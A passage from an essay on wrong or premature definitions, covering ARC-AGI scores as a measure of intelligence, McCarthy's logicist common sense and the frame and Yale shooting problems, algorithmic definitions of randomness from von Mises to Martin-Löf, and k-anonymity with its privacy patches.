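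On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same type, o3's score fell back to 3 percent, as Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025). The next version, ARC-AGI-3, dropped the examples and put the solver in small interactive environments without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported that people could solve every environment, while the leading models at the time scored under 1 percent. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The perfect score came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2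 scored 79 percent on the standard setup.

Dismissing these results because machines achieved them would be wrong. The tasks were new to the models, and Chollet designed them to resist memorization. Critics had for years cited low scores, such as 1 percent, as evidence against language models, so a score near 100 percent has to count in the models' favor.

But the definition is a ratio, and the tests mostly measure its numerator. Developers know what ARC tasks look like and can generate any number of similar ones for practice. ARC Prize reports what each run costs, which gives some indication of efficiency during the test but not of how much training came before. So a system with a full score might learn new things as quickly as a person, or it might have needed enormous preparation to do so on this family of tasks. To tell which, one would have to estimate the system's prior knowledge and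 experience, and nobody knows how to do that for a model trained on much of the internet.

Chollet has also suggested a simpler criterion: general intelligence will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines. That would explain why a new version of ARC-AGI follows each one that machines master, but it measures the remaining gap between people and machines, and a system could close that gap without learning efficiently. The two ARC-AGI-3 setups differed by nearly 30 points because of a change that people made outside the model. Anyone measuring the model's own intelligence has to decide whether to credit the model or those people for the difference. The same difficulty arose earlier with the table of differences that Newell supplied to GPS.

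## Common sense defined as logical deduction

In 1958, the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program that people could improve just by telling it things. It would store its knowledge as sentences in formal logic and choose what to do by proving that an action would lead to its goal. By McCarthy's definition, a program has common sense if it automatically deduces a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows. McCarthy's proposal is more specific than Newell and Simon's later hypothesis about symbol systems, because it requires the symbols to be sentences and the processing to be proof.

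McCarthy's example was a trip to the airport. The premises are that I am at my desk at home, my car is at home too, I can walk from the desk to the car, and I can drive from home to the airport. From these premises and some general rules about walking and driving, the program deduces that I should walk to the car.

At the conference where McCarthy presented the idea, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel doubted that this conclusion follows from such premises. A taxi might be cheaper, or I might decide to cancel the flight. McCarthy could add premises to exclude taxis and cancellations, but a critic could always think of another exception.

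### The frame problem

In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove that someone who looks up a person's number in the telephone book and dials it will get into conversation with that person. They described the world as a series of situations, with each action leading from one situation to the next. Their premises did not imply that the caller still has a telephone after opening the book, or that the other person is still at home, so the proof failed until they added both as premises.

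With m actions and n facts, one may need roughly m × n statements, most of them specifying what an action leaves unchanged. In a small world with 20 actions and 100 facts, where each action changes two facts, 40 statements describe the changes. Another 1,960 specify what stays the same, such as that eating breakfast does not move the car or that opening a book does not wake the neighbours. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

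"Things normally stay as they are" would cover all 1,960 cases, but it has exceptions that nobody can list in advance. Moving an object leaves its colour unchanged unless it is moved into a pot of paint, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* notes. In ordinary logic, a new premise never cancels an old conclusion, but new information can cancel an everyday conclusion. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) describes a student who meets an advisor on Thursdays. The student expects a meeting next Thursday, but will drop this conclusion on learning that the advisor will be out of town.

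Around 1980 researchers published several "nonmonotonic" logics, in which new premises can cancel old conclusions. McCarthy devised one, Raymond Reiter another, and Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle a third. McCarthy's remedy for the frame problem has two parts:

- A rule of persistence: if a fact holds before an event, and is not abnormal with respect to that event, it still holds afterwards.
- Minimization: assume as few abnormalities as the axioms allow.

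The second part can be stated exactly in terms of models, which are complete courses of events that fit the axioms. A model is minimal unless its abnormalities include all of another model's and at least one more. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model. For example, no axiom implies that being awake is abnormal with respect to eating breakfast. So if John is awake before breakfast, it follows that he is awake after it, even without an axiom about breakfast.

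### The Yale shooting problem

Steve Hanks and McDermott, both at Yale, tested this remedy on a story with three events. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at a person whom the later debate called Fred. They used four axioms:

1. Fred is alive at the start.
2. After loading, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting makes Fred dead, and his being alive is abnormal with respect to the shooting.
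4. Facts persist unless they are abnormal, as in McCarthy's rule.

Everyone expects Fred to die. But the axioms have two minimal models:

| | Fred dies | Fred survives |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| The only abnormality | being alive, when the shot is fired | being loaded, during the wait |

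Every model has at least one abnormality. The gun is loaded before the wait. If it is still loaded afterwards, the third axiom makes the shooting abnormal for Fred. If it has become unloaded, the fourth axiom makes that change abnormal. The two models in the table have exactly one abnormality each, and the abnormalities are different, so minimality gives no reason to prefer the model in which Fred dies. It therefore follows only that Fred is either alive or dead at the end.

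Reasoning backwards produces the strange model. If we assume that nothing abnormal happens to Fred at the shooting, the gun cannot have been loaded, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in Reiter's logic and in McDermott's own, and again when they represented time differently.

People seem to reason forwards in this story, assuming that each event is normal before considering the next. Yoav Shoham turned this into a rule that prefers models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. Under this rule Fred dies, because the shooting comes after the wait. But Hanks and McDermott pointed out that if several years passed before the shot, one might reasonably assume the gun was no longer loaded. In a harder case, found by Henry Kautz, someone parks a car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening. Shoham's rule implies that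 the car disappeared at the last possible moment, which nothing in the story supports.

Vladimir Lifschitz extended McCarthy's method to express a preference about time. Hanks and McDermott replied that one must already know which preference is right before writing it into the axiom, so "the criteria are justifying the axiom rather than the other way around". McCarthy's method had been attractive because one simple rule was supposed to work for every problem.

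### McDermott's renunciation and the replies

McDermott had worked within the logical programme for years before he renounced it in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987), which the journal *Computational Intelligence* published with replies from other researchers. The programme's supporters, whom he called logicists, held that one should write down what a program must know before writing the program, and that the program would then use this knowledge largely by deduction. McDermott objected that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". His counterexamples included working out whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain and inferring the cause of an empty soda cup.

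He also considered a defence in which a second theory describes how to use the facts in the first. He answered that if the second theory can contain anything at all, "we might as well admit that we are programming after all".

Two unsigned notes from October 1986, kept in McCarthy's files, defend the programme. *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986) replaces the question of which inferences are deductions with the question of which ones people can usefully carry out as deductions. Someone who has never studied geometry may see from a picture that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles. Since Euclid, people have also been able to prove it. According to the note, turning another part of the world into deductive mathematics has always taken years of slow work, and everyday physics will too.

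This is a fair answer to McDermott's remark, but it weakens McCarthy's definition. If people can reach a conclusion about triangles by looking at a picture, and only later find a deduction of it, then common sense about triangles does not consist in deducing things about them. The deduction is one way to reproduce a conclusion they have already reached.

Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought McDermott had not gone far enough. Logic shows whether a line of reasoning is sound, but it does not help to find it. They also rejected writing the knowledge down first, because in their experience experts discover much of what they know only when they watch a program get something wrong.

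Carl Hewitt of MIT considered inconsistency the worse difficulty. His draft reply, *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (Hewitt, 1986), uses the example of whether the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant is safe on a given day. One reasonable small theory of the plant implies that it is safe, and another implies that it is not. Deduction works well within each theory but offers no way to choose between them. Combining them into a single set of axioms makes every statement provable, because in standard logic a contradiction implies everything.

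McDermott's former co-author Doyle (1987) replied in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* and agreed that most reasoning is not deductive. Two people with the same beliefs may draw different conclusions because they have different aims. Doyle still thought that researchers should specify what a program is to do before writing it, but they needed the right concepts for this, and "most known formal concepts are apparently inadequate". Although he favoured formalizing, he came close to admitting that the exact definitions had come too early.

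### How the narrow problem was solved

*Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), a point-by-point reply in McCarthy's files, reports that McCarthy's group had produced two formalisms that dealt with "Fred's death" within months. Many other solutions followed. Baker and Ginsberg added another response in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, where they joked that it was hard to imagine what one more could contribute.

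One proposal was to make abnormality depend on the present facts and not on how they came about. Right after the loading, Fred is alive and the gun is loaded, so a shot at that moment would kill him. Both models therefore include the abnormality of Fred dying from such a shot, whether or not anyone shoots then. The model in which Fred survives also includes the abnormality of the gun mysteriously becoming unloaded, so it is no longer minimal.

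Another approach avoids minimization altogether. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* describes an idea that Andrew Haas published in 1987, which is to state which actions could have produced a given change. If a robot was holding an object and now is not, for example, it must have put the object down. In 1991 Reiter developed this into what he called successor-state axioms, one for each fact. Each axiom says that the fact holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. For the Yale story, with the sensible addition that firing empties the gun, two axioms are enough:

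- The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading it, or it was loaded before and the action was neither unloading nor firing it.
- Fred is alive after an action if and only if he was alive before and the action was not firing a loaded gun at him.

Waiting is neither unloading nor firing, so the gun is still loaded when someone fires it, and Fred dies. This is the only answer ordinary logic gives. In the world of 20 actions and 100 facts, 100 of these axioms replace the 40 statements about changes and the 1,960 about what stays the same. Reiter added one axiom per action specifying when that action is possible, for a total of 120.

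Successor-state axioms keep the number of statements small, but Thielscher (1999) points out in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* that inference remains a problem. To find out which of 100 facts hold after 50 actions, a program may have to work out each fact separately after every action, which takes up to 5,000 steps. Thielscher's axioms instead describe how an action changes the whole state, so the unaffected facts carry over together.

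In a 1997 book, Murray Shanahan set out a method that kept minimization but applied it in separate stages. One first minimizes the list of events and the list of what each event does, without using the rule of persistence. Since nobody has said that waiting unloads guns, one concludes that it doesn't. One then applies the rule of persistence to work out what happens to Fred. The events and their effects are already settled by then, so one can't avoid Fred's death by assuming that the gun was unloaded.

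In a published debate, Shanahan and Hayes (1998) disagreed about how much the puzzle had mattered. Hayes had never been impressed by it because it did not seem a problem to him. Shanahan answered that one should distinguish the story from the difficulty it exposes, which arises only for certain approaches to the frame problem.

Nearly everyone agreed immediately that the logics should conclude that Fred dies, and researchers revised them until they gave that result. By the standard suggested earlier, the first formalization of "things normally stay as they are" was wrong but not premature. The frame problem is now largely solved for actions with known and definite effects.

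But Reiter's axioms are correct only if someone has listed every action that can affect each fact. The person who writes that a gun stays loaded unless someone unloads or fires it has already decided that waiting, sneezing and closing the door do not matter. This judgment is much of what people mean by common sense about guns, and the person supplies it, just as Newell supplied the table of differences to GPS.

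### Whether deduction gave machines common sense

The largest attempt to write down everyday knowledge was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. By the time Lenat published *CYC* (1995), his team had spent a person-century on the project and entered about a million axioms by hand. These included the facts that people have to be awake to eat, and that one can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Lenat described a range of applications, but Cyc never came to understand ordinary stories as a child does.

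Much later, the survey *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* still defended the study of such axioms, but admitted that researchers did not know how to represent most of the knowledge a reader needs to understand short, simple texts. One of its sample questions is what would happen if the water level in a lake rose again a month later. Specialists in nonmonotonic logic also had doubts. In the *NRAC Panel Discussion on Theory Evaluation*, one participant referred to the "miserable state of research" in the field, and David Poole expected a revolution once people had to take uncertainty into account explicitly.

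These failures suggest that the definition was premature, though they do not by themselves refute the programme, since its defenders had asked to be given many years. In *Rigor mortis*, Birnbaum (1991) compared defining "knowledge" and "belief" at that stage to biologists trying to define "life" a century earlier. Birnbaum also objected to a reply in which Nils Nilsson argued that, within computer science, AI has a special claim only on explicitly stated knowledge, not on procedures. Birnbaum said this view would exclude seeing, paying attention and controlling movement from AI. If so, the formalism was determining what the field should study.

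*Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* calls logic "the only game in town" and says the only real way to beat the logicists would be to find a method that is "a lot better and isn't just logic in disguise". Large language models are such a method. Ask one about the lake, or about Fred, and it gives a sensible answer. If the loaded gun sat in a damp cellar for thirty years, the model will mention that it may not fire. Sensible answers to the standard version of Fred's story are weak evidence of common sense, because the models learned from texts that discuss it, but they also handle many variations that nobody has written down. They still make mistakes, including some that no child would make, but their everyday knowledge is far broader than that of any system built from axioms, and they acquired it by training on text, without anyone stating the axioms.

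A logicist could answer that training has produced something like axioms and deduction inside the network. Perhaps it has in places, but the original proposal was that people could state the knowledge and the rules, and nobody has extracted a usable set of either from a model. The notes also contain a prediction that anyone who devises a way to express general common sense will end up reintroducing most of logic. This prediction has held up better, because language models express common sense in ordinary language, which has words for "not", "every" and "if".

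McCarthy's description of what a program with common sense should do has also held up well. If "deduces" means only "works out", a language model satisfies his definition in most everyday conversations, and people can change its behaviour by telling it things, as he wanted for the Advice Taker. He was wrong about the mechanism. Unlike language models, proof would have given users a list of the assumptions behind each conclusion and a guarantee that the conclusion follows from them. In mathematics people can now have both, because a model can search for a proof and a separate program can check it, much as Bobrow and Stefik recommended. Nobody has yet written axioms good enough to check an answer about the trip to the airport.

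## The definition of a random sequence, and its repair

Mathematicians started with a wrong definition of a random sequence but have since largely settled on another. If a supposedly fair coin lands heads 100 times in a row, people suspect a trick. Yet a fair coin produces that sequence with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the same as any other sequence of 100 tosses. Bienvenu and Shen (2009) point out in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* that classical probability theory does not explain why one sequence looks suspicious and another does not.

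### Von Mises's collectives

In 1919 the applied mathematician Richard von Mises tried to base the whole theory of probability on random sequences, which he called collectives. For a coin, a collective is an endless series of tosses that meets two conditions:

- As the tosses continue, the proportion of heads approaches a limit. Von Mises defined the probability of heads as this limit.
- The proportion approaches the same limit in every endless subsequence that one can select by an admissible rule. The rule may use the position of a toss and the results before it, but not the result of the toss itself.

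The second condition excludes a series that alternates between heads and tails. Half of its tosses are heads, but selecting every second toss gives either all heads or all tails. Von Mises regarded this condition as a fact of experience, since gamblers had invented many systems for beating casinos and all had failed in the long run.

Von Mises did not say exactly which rules were admissible. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, he wrote that his theory aimed only at "a description of certain observable phenomena", such as games of chance. According to Vitányi's *Randomness*, von Mises considered the exact formulation secondary and thought it should rest on empirical evidence. *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness II* (Tadaki, 2019) adds that von Mises saw no canonical choice of rules.

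Critics soon noticed that the definition is empty if every rule is admissible. In any series with infinitely many heads, the positions of the heads can be listed. "Select exactly these positions" is then a rule that uses only positions, and it selects only heads. So no series can have a stable limit of 1/2, or any limit other than 0 and 1. Nobody could apply this rule without already knowing the results, but von Mises's wording did not exclude it.

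### Wald's and Church's restrictions

In the 1930s Abraham Wald proved that collectives exist for any countable set of rules, meaning a set whose members one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. A language has only countably many sentences, so people can state only countably many rules in it.

Wald's construction is simple when there are only a few rules. Before each toss, note which rules select it. Tosses that exactly the same rules select form a group, and within each group the results alternate, starting with heads. Suppose the rules are "select every toss" and "select every toss that follows a tail". The construction gives

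H T H H T T H H T T H H …

The tosses that follow a tail alternate H, T, H, T, and so do the remaining tosses, so half the tosses selected by either rule are heads. A third rule, "select a toss if the last two were heads", would select only tails from this series, but including it from the start would have produced a different series. For an endless list of rules, Wald added them one at a time.

Whether a sequence is a collective in Wald's sense depends on which rules are on the list. In *On the Concept of a Random Sequence*, Church (1940) proposed a natural list, consisting of all the rules that a computer program could carry out. He argued that a roulette player cannot use a system without a way to calculate which bets to make. Church and Alan Turing had recently given exact definitions of what can be calculated, and Turing had proved them equivalent.

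Church's definition excludes every sequence that a program can generate, since another program could then pick out only the heads. Some weaker definitions admit sequences such as 123456789101112…, the whole numbers written in order, because every block of digits appears as often as it would by chance, even though anyone can predict the next digit. Church thought that no definition less strict than his own could even approximately represent what von Mises had intended.

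### Ville's theorem

In 1939, a year before Church's paper appeared, the French mathematician Jean Ville had published a theorem that also applies to Church's definition. Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein state and prove it in *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville*. With the roles of heads and tails exchanged, it says that for any countable set of selection rules there is a series in which

- the proportion of heads approaches 1/2,
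- it also approaches 1/2 in every endless subsequence that one of the rules selects, and
- at no point have there been more tails than heads.

The short series above has the last property, because within each group you can pair every tail with the head before it. Bienvenu and Shen point out that Wald's construction, which saved von Mises's definition from being empty, already produced such series, though Wald did not discuss this.

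A fair coin would not behave like this, because the probability that tails never take the lead is about 8 percent for 100 tosses, 0.8 percent for 10,000 and 0.08 percent for a million, and it approaches zero as the tosses continue.

A gambler who bets a dollar on heads every time could also eventually win any amount, without ever going into debt, from a one-sided series that passes all of Church's rules. For every whole number n, these rules include "select a toss whenever heads lead by exactly n". Suppose the lead returned to some number infinitely often, and let n be the smallest such number. From some point on, every toss made at a lead of n must be heads, or the lead would fall to n − 1 infinitely often. The rule for n would then select almost nothing but heads, and the series would fail Church's definition. So the lead, which equals the gambler's winnings in dollars, must grow beyond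 every limit.

Von Mises's conditions miss this because the winnings grow more slowly than the number of bets. If the gambler is 100 dollars ahead after a million one-dollar bets on heads, 50.005 percent of the tosses were heads. The conditions rule out systems that permanently change the proportion of heads, but a system can make money without doing that.

Adding more rules does not help, because Ville's theorem holds for every countable set of them. Adding a clause that forbids one-sided series would not be enough either, because a series can also be too regular in other ways. In a million tosses of a fair coin, the lead of heads or tails averages about 800. In a series that Wald's method builds from five rules, the lead can never exceed 32, the number of possible groups. Lieb and colleagues show that the lead can be made to grow as slowly as one likes, even with an infinite list of rules.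 The law of the iterated logarithm, a standard theorem about coin tossing, requires much larger swings.

In *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville* (2009), a 1955 account of his own work, Ville recalls asking whether classical probability theory could prove properties of random sequences that von Mises's theory could not. It could. One-sided convergence, for example, was "a peculiarity that the probability calculus excludes". Von Mises needed stable frequency to define probability, but he had treated it as if it were the whole of randomness, when it is only one of many properties of random sequences.

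One defense of von Mises, which Bienvenu and Shen mention, is that his conditions were only meant to describe what probability requires. On that reading, Ville's theorem does not refute him. But a theory about collectives then cannot prove the laws that some collectives violate, even though people expect a fair coin to obey those laws too.

Ville proposed replacing selection rules with betting strategies, which he called martingales. A player starts with one dollar and may bet any part of their money on each toss at even odds, but may not borrow. A sequence is random if no strategy on some countable list makes unlimited money from it. The probabilist William Feller, reviewing an early paper of Ville's, could not understand why anyone would want this change. Church could have combined Ville's strategies with computability, but he kept von Mises's selection rules.

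### Martin-Löf's tests

In the mid-1960s Per Martin-Löf, a Swedish mathematician who had gone to Moscow to work with Andrei Kolmogorov, found a definition of a random sequence that most specialists now accept. He stopped concentrating on frequencies and asked what laws of probability have in common, as *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) explains.

Such a law holds with probability one. It seems natural to call a series random if it obeys every law of this kind, but no series does. For any particular series x, "the result is not x" holds with probability one, and x violates it. Von Mises's definition had the same problem when every selection rule was admissible, and Martin-Löf solved it much as Church had, by considering only laws that a program can test. The definition in Martin-Löf's *The Definition of Random Sequences* (1966) amounts to this:

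1. A test has levels of significance, as in statistics: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.
2. At each level, a program lists beginnings to reject, such as "ten heads in a row". It may go on listing forever, but the probability that a fair coin produces any of the listed beginnings must not exceed the level.
3. A series fails the test if it has a rejected beginning at every level, however strict.
4. A series is random if it fails no such test.

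Ville's one-sided series fail the repaired definition of randomness. At level 1/8, a program can reject every beginning of 100 tosses in which tails never lead, because these beginnings have a total probability of 8 percent, below the 12.5 percent limit. At level 1/1,024, it can reject such beginnings of a million tosses, and at stricter levels it can use longer ones.

There are only countably many programs, so the series that fail at least one test have a total probability of zero. Martin-Löf also showed that a program can list all the tests and combine them into a universal one. The universal test at level 1/8 combines the first test on the list at level 1/16, the second at 1/32 and so on, because these levels add up to 1/8. A series is random exactly when it passes the universal test, and every universal test gives the same random series.

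For coins with an unknown bias, Martin-Löf tested each sequence by comparing it only with others that have the same number of heads. This treats all orders alike, as exchangeability does, and assumes nothing about frequencies. He then proved that in any sequence that passes all these tests, the proportion of heads approaches a limit. Von Mises had to assume that this limit exists in his definition, which Martin-Löf called "somewhat arbitrary."

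### Incompressibility and betting

Kolmogorov had measured the randomness of a series by the length of the shortest program that prints it. *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (Franklin and Porter, 2020) compares 50,000 ones with the record of 50,000 tosses of a fair coin. A short program can print the ones, but a program that prints the tosses will very probably have to contain most of them. Among series of any given length, fewer than one in 1,000 have a program more than ten bits shorter than the series, because there are too few short programs. The rarity of such series explains why 100 heads look suspicious, although no sharp line separates random from non-random finite series.

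An infinite sequence could be defined as random if no initial segment can be printed by a program much shorter than the segment itself. But Martin-Löf found that no sequence meets this definition, because every sequence has infinitely many initial segments that a program about log₂ n bits shorter can print, where n is the segment's length. In the early 1970s Leonid Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr independently found a version that works. It uses only programs that indicate where they end, so that no program is the beginning of another. A sequence is random in Martin-Löf's sense if and only if, for some constant c, no initial segment can be printed by such a program more than c bits shorter than the segment.

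The choice of programming language does not affect which series are random, because one can adjust c to allow for it. By contrast, this choice can reverse a ranking in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

Schnorr also connected the definition with Ville's betting strategies. He showed that a sequence is random in Martin-Löf's sense if and only if no strategy of a certain kind makes unlimited money from it. For each such strategy, a program must be able to produce increasingly close estimates of the player's capital from below, but it need not give a bound on their error.

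So tests, compression and betting all lead to the same sequences. Khrennikov (2015) reports in *Randomness: quantum versus classical* that some researchers accept this as the true notion of randomness, a claim they call the Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis, and consider the problem solved. Like the claim that Church and Turing captured calculation, the thesis equates an exact concept with an informal one, so nobody can prove it. *The Distribution Postulate in Algorithmic Bohmian Mechanics* (2026) says that Martin-Löf's definition provides "precisely what one should want".

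### Schnorr's and Porter's objections

Schnorr considered Martin-Löf's definition too strong, even though he had proved two of the equivalences, and he called the series that satisfy it "hyperrandom". He saw no reason to allow strategies whose capital a program can approximate only from below. If a program must be able to calculate the capital to any desired accuracy, fewer strategies are available and more series count as random. He also objected that a gambler's winnings might grow too slowly for anyone to notice. Counting only wins that exceed some computable rate of growth gives a still wider class. Mathematicians now call its members Schnorr random.

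Letting players bet on the tosses in any order, perhaps looking at toss 1,000 before betting on toss 7, does not answer the first objection. Liu and Meng (2026) proved in *Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness* that computable strategies with this freedom do not lead back to Martin-Löf's definition, so they cannot replace the strategies Schnorr disliked. The series of tosses in their proof contain hidden patterns, the simplest of which is a group of three tosses that always includes an even number of heads. A test can check many possible patterns after the tosses are known, but a player must identify the right three while one of them is still unread.

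Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Base dependence and lowness for Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness*, reports that the proof has passed the proof checker Lean, and shows that if randomness is defined by betting in any order, a number can be random when written in base 4 but not in base 2. This is a clear case of language dependence, and it counts against that definition. It does not count against Schnorr, because neither Martin-Löf's definition nor Schnorr's two alternatives depend on the base.

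Christopher Porter doubts that there is a single correct definition of randomness. *The Equivalence of Definitions of Algorithmic Randomness* (Porter 2021) denies that agreement between differently worded definitions is evidence that they capture the intuitive concept. The history gives this view some support. Schnorr randomness also has equivalent definitions, one by tests and one by betting, so agreement does not single out Martin-Löf's version. The definitions that agree with Martin-Löf's also had to be adjusted to do so, because neither ordinary programs nor fully computable betting strategies gave the same class of sequences.

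An earlier article, Porter's *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016), argues that we should judge these definitions by whether they capture what it is to be typical, rather than by the intuitive concept. "Typical" here is understood through the many theorems that hold "almost everywhere", meaning for all cases except a set with probability zero. Different theorems may then call for different definitions.

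The agreement is good evidence that Martin-Löf's concept does not depend on the details of one formulation, but poor evidence that it is the only acceptable one. The remaining dispute is narrow, because Martin-Löf's definition and both of Schnorr's exclude Ville's one-sided series, and they disagree only about series that no program can generate and that nobody would encounter in real gambling.

### What von Mises lacked

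In 1919 there was no exact account of what a program can calculate, so von Mises had no principled way to restrict his rules. By the standard suggested earlier, his definition was premature, because nobody could check it without knowing which rules were allowed. Church's version was wrong but not premature, because it was exact enough for mathematicians to compare with the laws of probability. Ville had already found a law that it did not guarantee.

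The repair also required giving up von Mises's plan to define probability in terms of random sequences. Martin-Löf's tests for a fair coin use probabilities from the beginning, to limit what a program may reject. Martin-Löf's version for biased coins needs only counting, and Tadaki reports that he regarded it as the collective von Mises had wanted to define. But few people have used it to rebuild probability theory. Franklin and Porter note that research on definitions of randomness has moved away from the original aim of providing a foundation for probability.

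## The definition of privacy for published data

Hospitals and statistical offices use definitions of privacy to decide what data to publish, so a wrong definition can expose people's medical records.

In the 1990s many organizations that published data believed that removing names, addresses and phone numbers made records anonymous. *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information* (Samarati and Sweeney, 1998) showed that this was wrong, using a city's voter list that cost twenty dollars. Of the 54,805 voters, 12 percent had a birth date that no other voter shared. Birth date and sex together identified 29 percent uniquely, and birth date and five-digit ZIP code identified 69 percent. Medical records without names often contained the same details, so anyone could match them to the voter list and put names to diagnoses.

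Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, describes re-identifying William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts. A state commission had given researchers the insurance records of about 135,000 state employees and their families. On the Cambridge voter list, six people had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, doubts that the voter list proved the match, because an unregistered resident might have shared Weld's birth date, sex and ZIP code. But this objection affects only how certain the match was, and Weld was not unusual. Sweeney had estimated from 1990 census figures that the combination of ZIP code, sex and birth date was probably unique for 87 percent of Americans.

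### k-anonymity on a small table

Samarati and Sweeney used the term "quasi-identifier" for a set of details that someone could look up elsewhere, such as ZIP code, sex and birth date. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of these details in the table appears in at least k rows. Publishers can achieve this by making the details less precise or leaving rows out.

Suppose a clinic has six patients and chooses k = 3. It publishes only the last three columns of this table:

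| Patient | ZIP code and age | Published ZIP code | Published age | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 02138, 36 | 0213* | 30–39 | hepatitis |
| Bella | 02139, 31 | 0213* | 30–39 | asthma |
| Carl | 02134, 38 | 0213* | 30–39 | diabetes |
| David | 02141, 54 | 0214* | 50–59 | cancer |
| Emma | 02142, 57 | 0214* | 50–59 | cancer |
| Frank | 02141, 51 | 0214* | 50–59 | cancer |

A neighbour who knows Anna's age, her ZIP code and that she went to this clinic can narrow her record down to three rows, but can't tell which one is hers. David's neighbour also finds three rows, but they all contain the same diagnosis, so the neighbour learns David's diagnosis without knowing which row is his.

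Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues call this a homogeneity attack in *ℓ-Diversity* and estimate how common such groups would be. If 60,000 records with three equally common diagnoses are split into groups of five, the probability that everyone in a group has the same diagnosis is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. About 148 of the 12,000 groups would therefore have a single diagnosis, exposing about 740 people.

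Readers could have noticed the problem in 2002, when Sweeney illustrated the definition with an 11-row table where k = 2. In that table, both black women born in 1965 have hypertension, and both white men born in 1967 have chest pain.

Combining tables causes a different failure. Suppose a second clinic also publishes a 3-anonymous table, and its group for ZIP code 0213* and ages 35–44 contains hepatitis, epilepsy and migraine. If Anna's neighbour knows that she went to both clinics for the same illness, the neighbour can infer that it is hepatitis, the only diagnosis in both groups, even though each table meets the definition.

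Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, tested this attack on two census databases. They drew two samples from each database, with 5,000 people in common, and made each sample k-anonymous separately, with k = 5. Comparing the two releases revealed the exact occupation of about 12 percent of the shared people in one database and about 60 percent in the other. Ganta and colleagues did not call this a flaw, since k-anonymity was not designed for independent releases. Sweeney had described a similar attack that used two releases of the same data, and advised publishers to base later releases on earlier ones, which two clinics can't do if they don't know of each other's plans.

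### Two patches

Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed ℓ-diversity, which requires every group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" diagnoses. An attacker then needs ℓ − 1 additional facts, such as that Anna doesn't have asthma, to narrow the possibilities to one diagnosis. The clinic could merge its two groups into one, with ZIP code 021** and ages 30–59. This group contains four diagnoses, but half its members have cancer, so David's neighbour would still put the chance that he has it at 50 percent. Whether this is acceptable depends on what "well-represented" means. The general principle leaves that open, but Machanavajjhala and colleagues offered several exact versions.

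In *t-Closeness*, Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007) showed that ℓ-diversity is both too strict and too weak. Their example is a virus test on 10,000 people, of whom 1 percent are positive. A group in which everyone is negative fails the requirement, although few people would mind being known to be negative. A group in which half are positive passes, although anyone known to belong to it now seems to have a 50 percent chance of being infected instead of 1 percent. ℓ-diversity also does not account for what the values mean. A group whose only diagnoses are gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer has three different values, but it reveals that everyone in it has a stomach disease.

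Li and colleagues therefore required the mix of diagnoses in each group to be within a distance t of the mix in the whole table. Their distance accounts for how similar the diagnoses are. They admitted that it was unclear how t relates to what an observer learns. If 1 percent of the table and 11 percent of a group are positive for a disease, the distance is the same as if the figures were 40 and 50 percent. But the chance that a person is positive is eleven times as high in the group as in the table in the first case, and only a quarter higher in the second. A small t also removes the patterns that medical researchers look for. If t is zero, every group has the same mix of diagnoses, so the table can't show that a disease becomes more common with age.

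Ganta and colleagues found that both patches reduced the damage from separate releases but still allowed considerable breaches, since two diverse lists may have only one entry in common. The patches also made the data much coarser. In one database, the average group had 45 people under k-anonymity, about 450 with ℓ-diversity added and almost 1,300 with t-closeness.

Everyone in this debate accepted the homogeneity example and tried to repair the definition. By the standard suggested earlier, k-anonymity was wrong as a definition of privacy but not premature. Sweeney wanted to protect people's identities, and the clinic's table does that, because nobody can tell which row is David's. Li and colleagues point out that earlier work had already distinguished revealing which record is someone's from revealing a fact about them. People who adopted k-anonymity as a definition of privacy needed protection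 against both.

### From the table to the procedure

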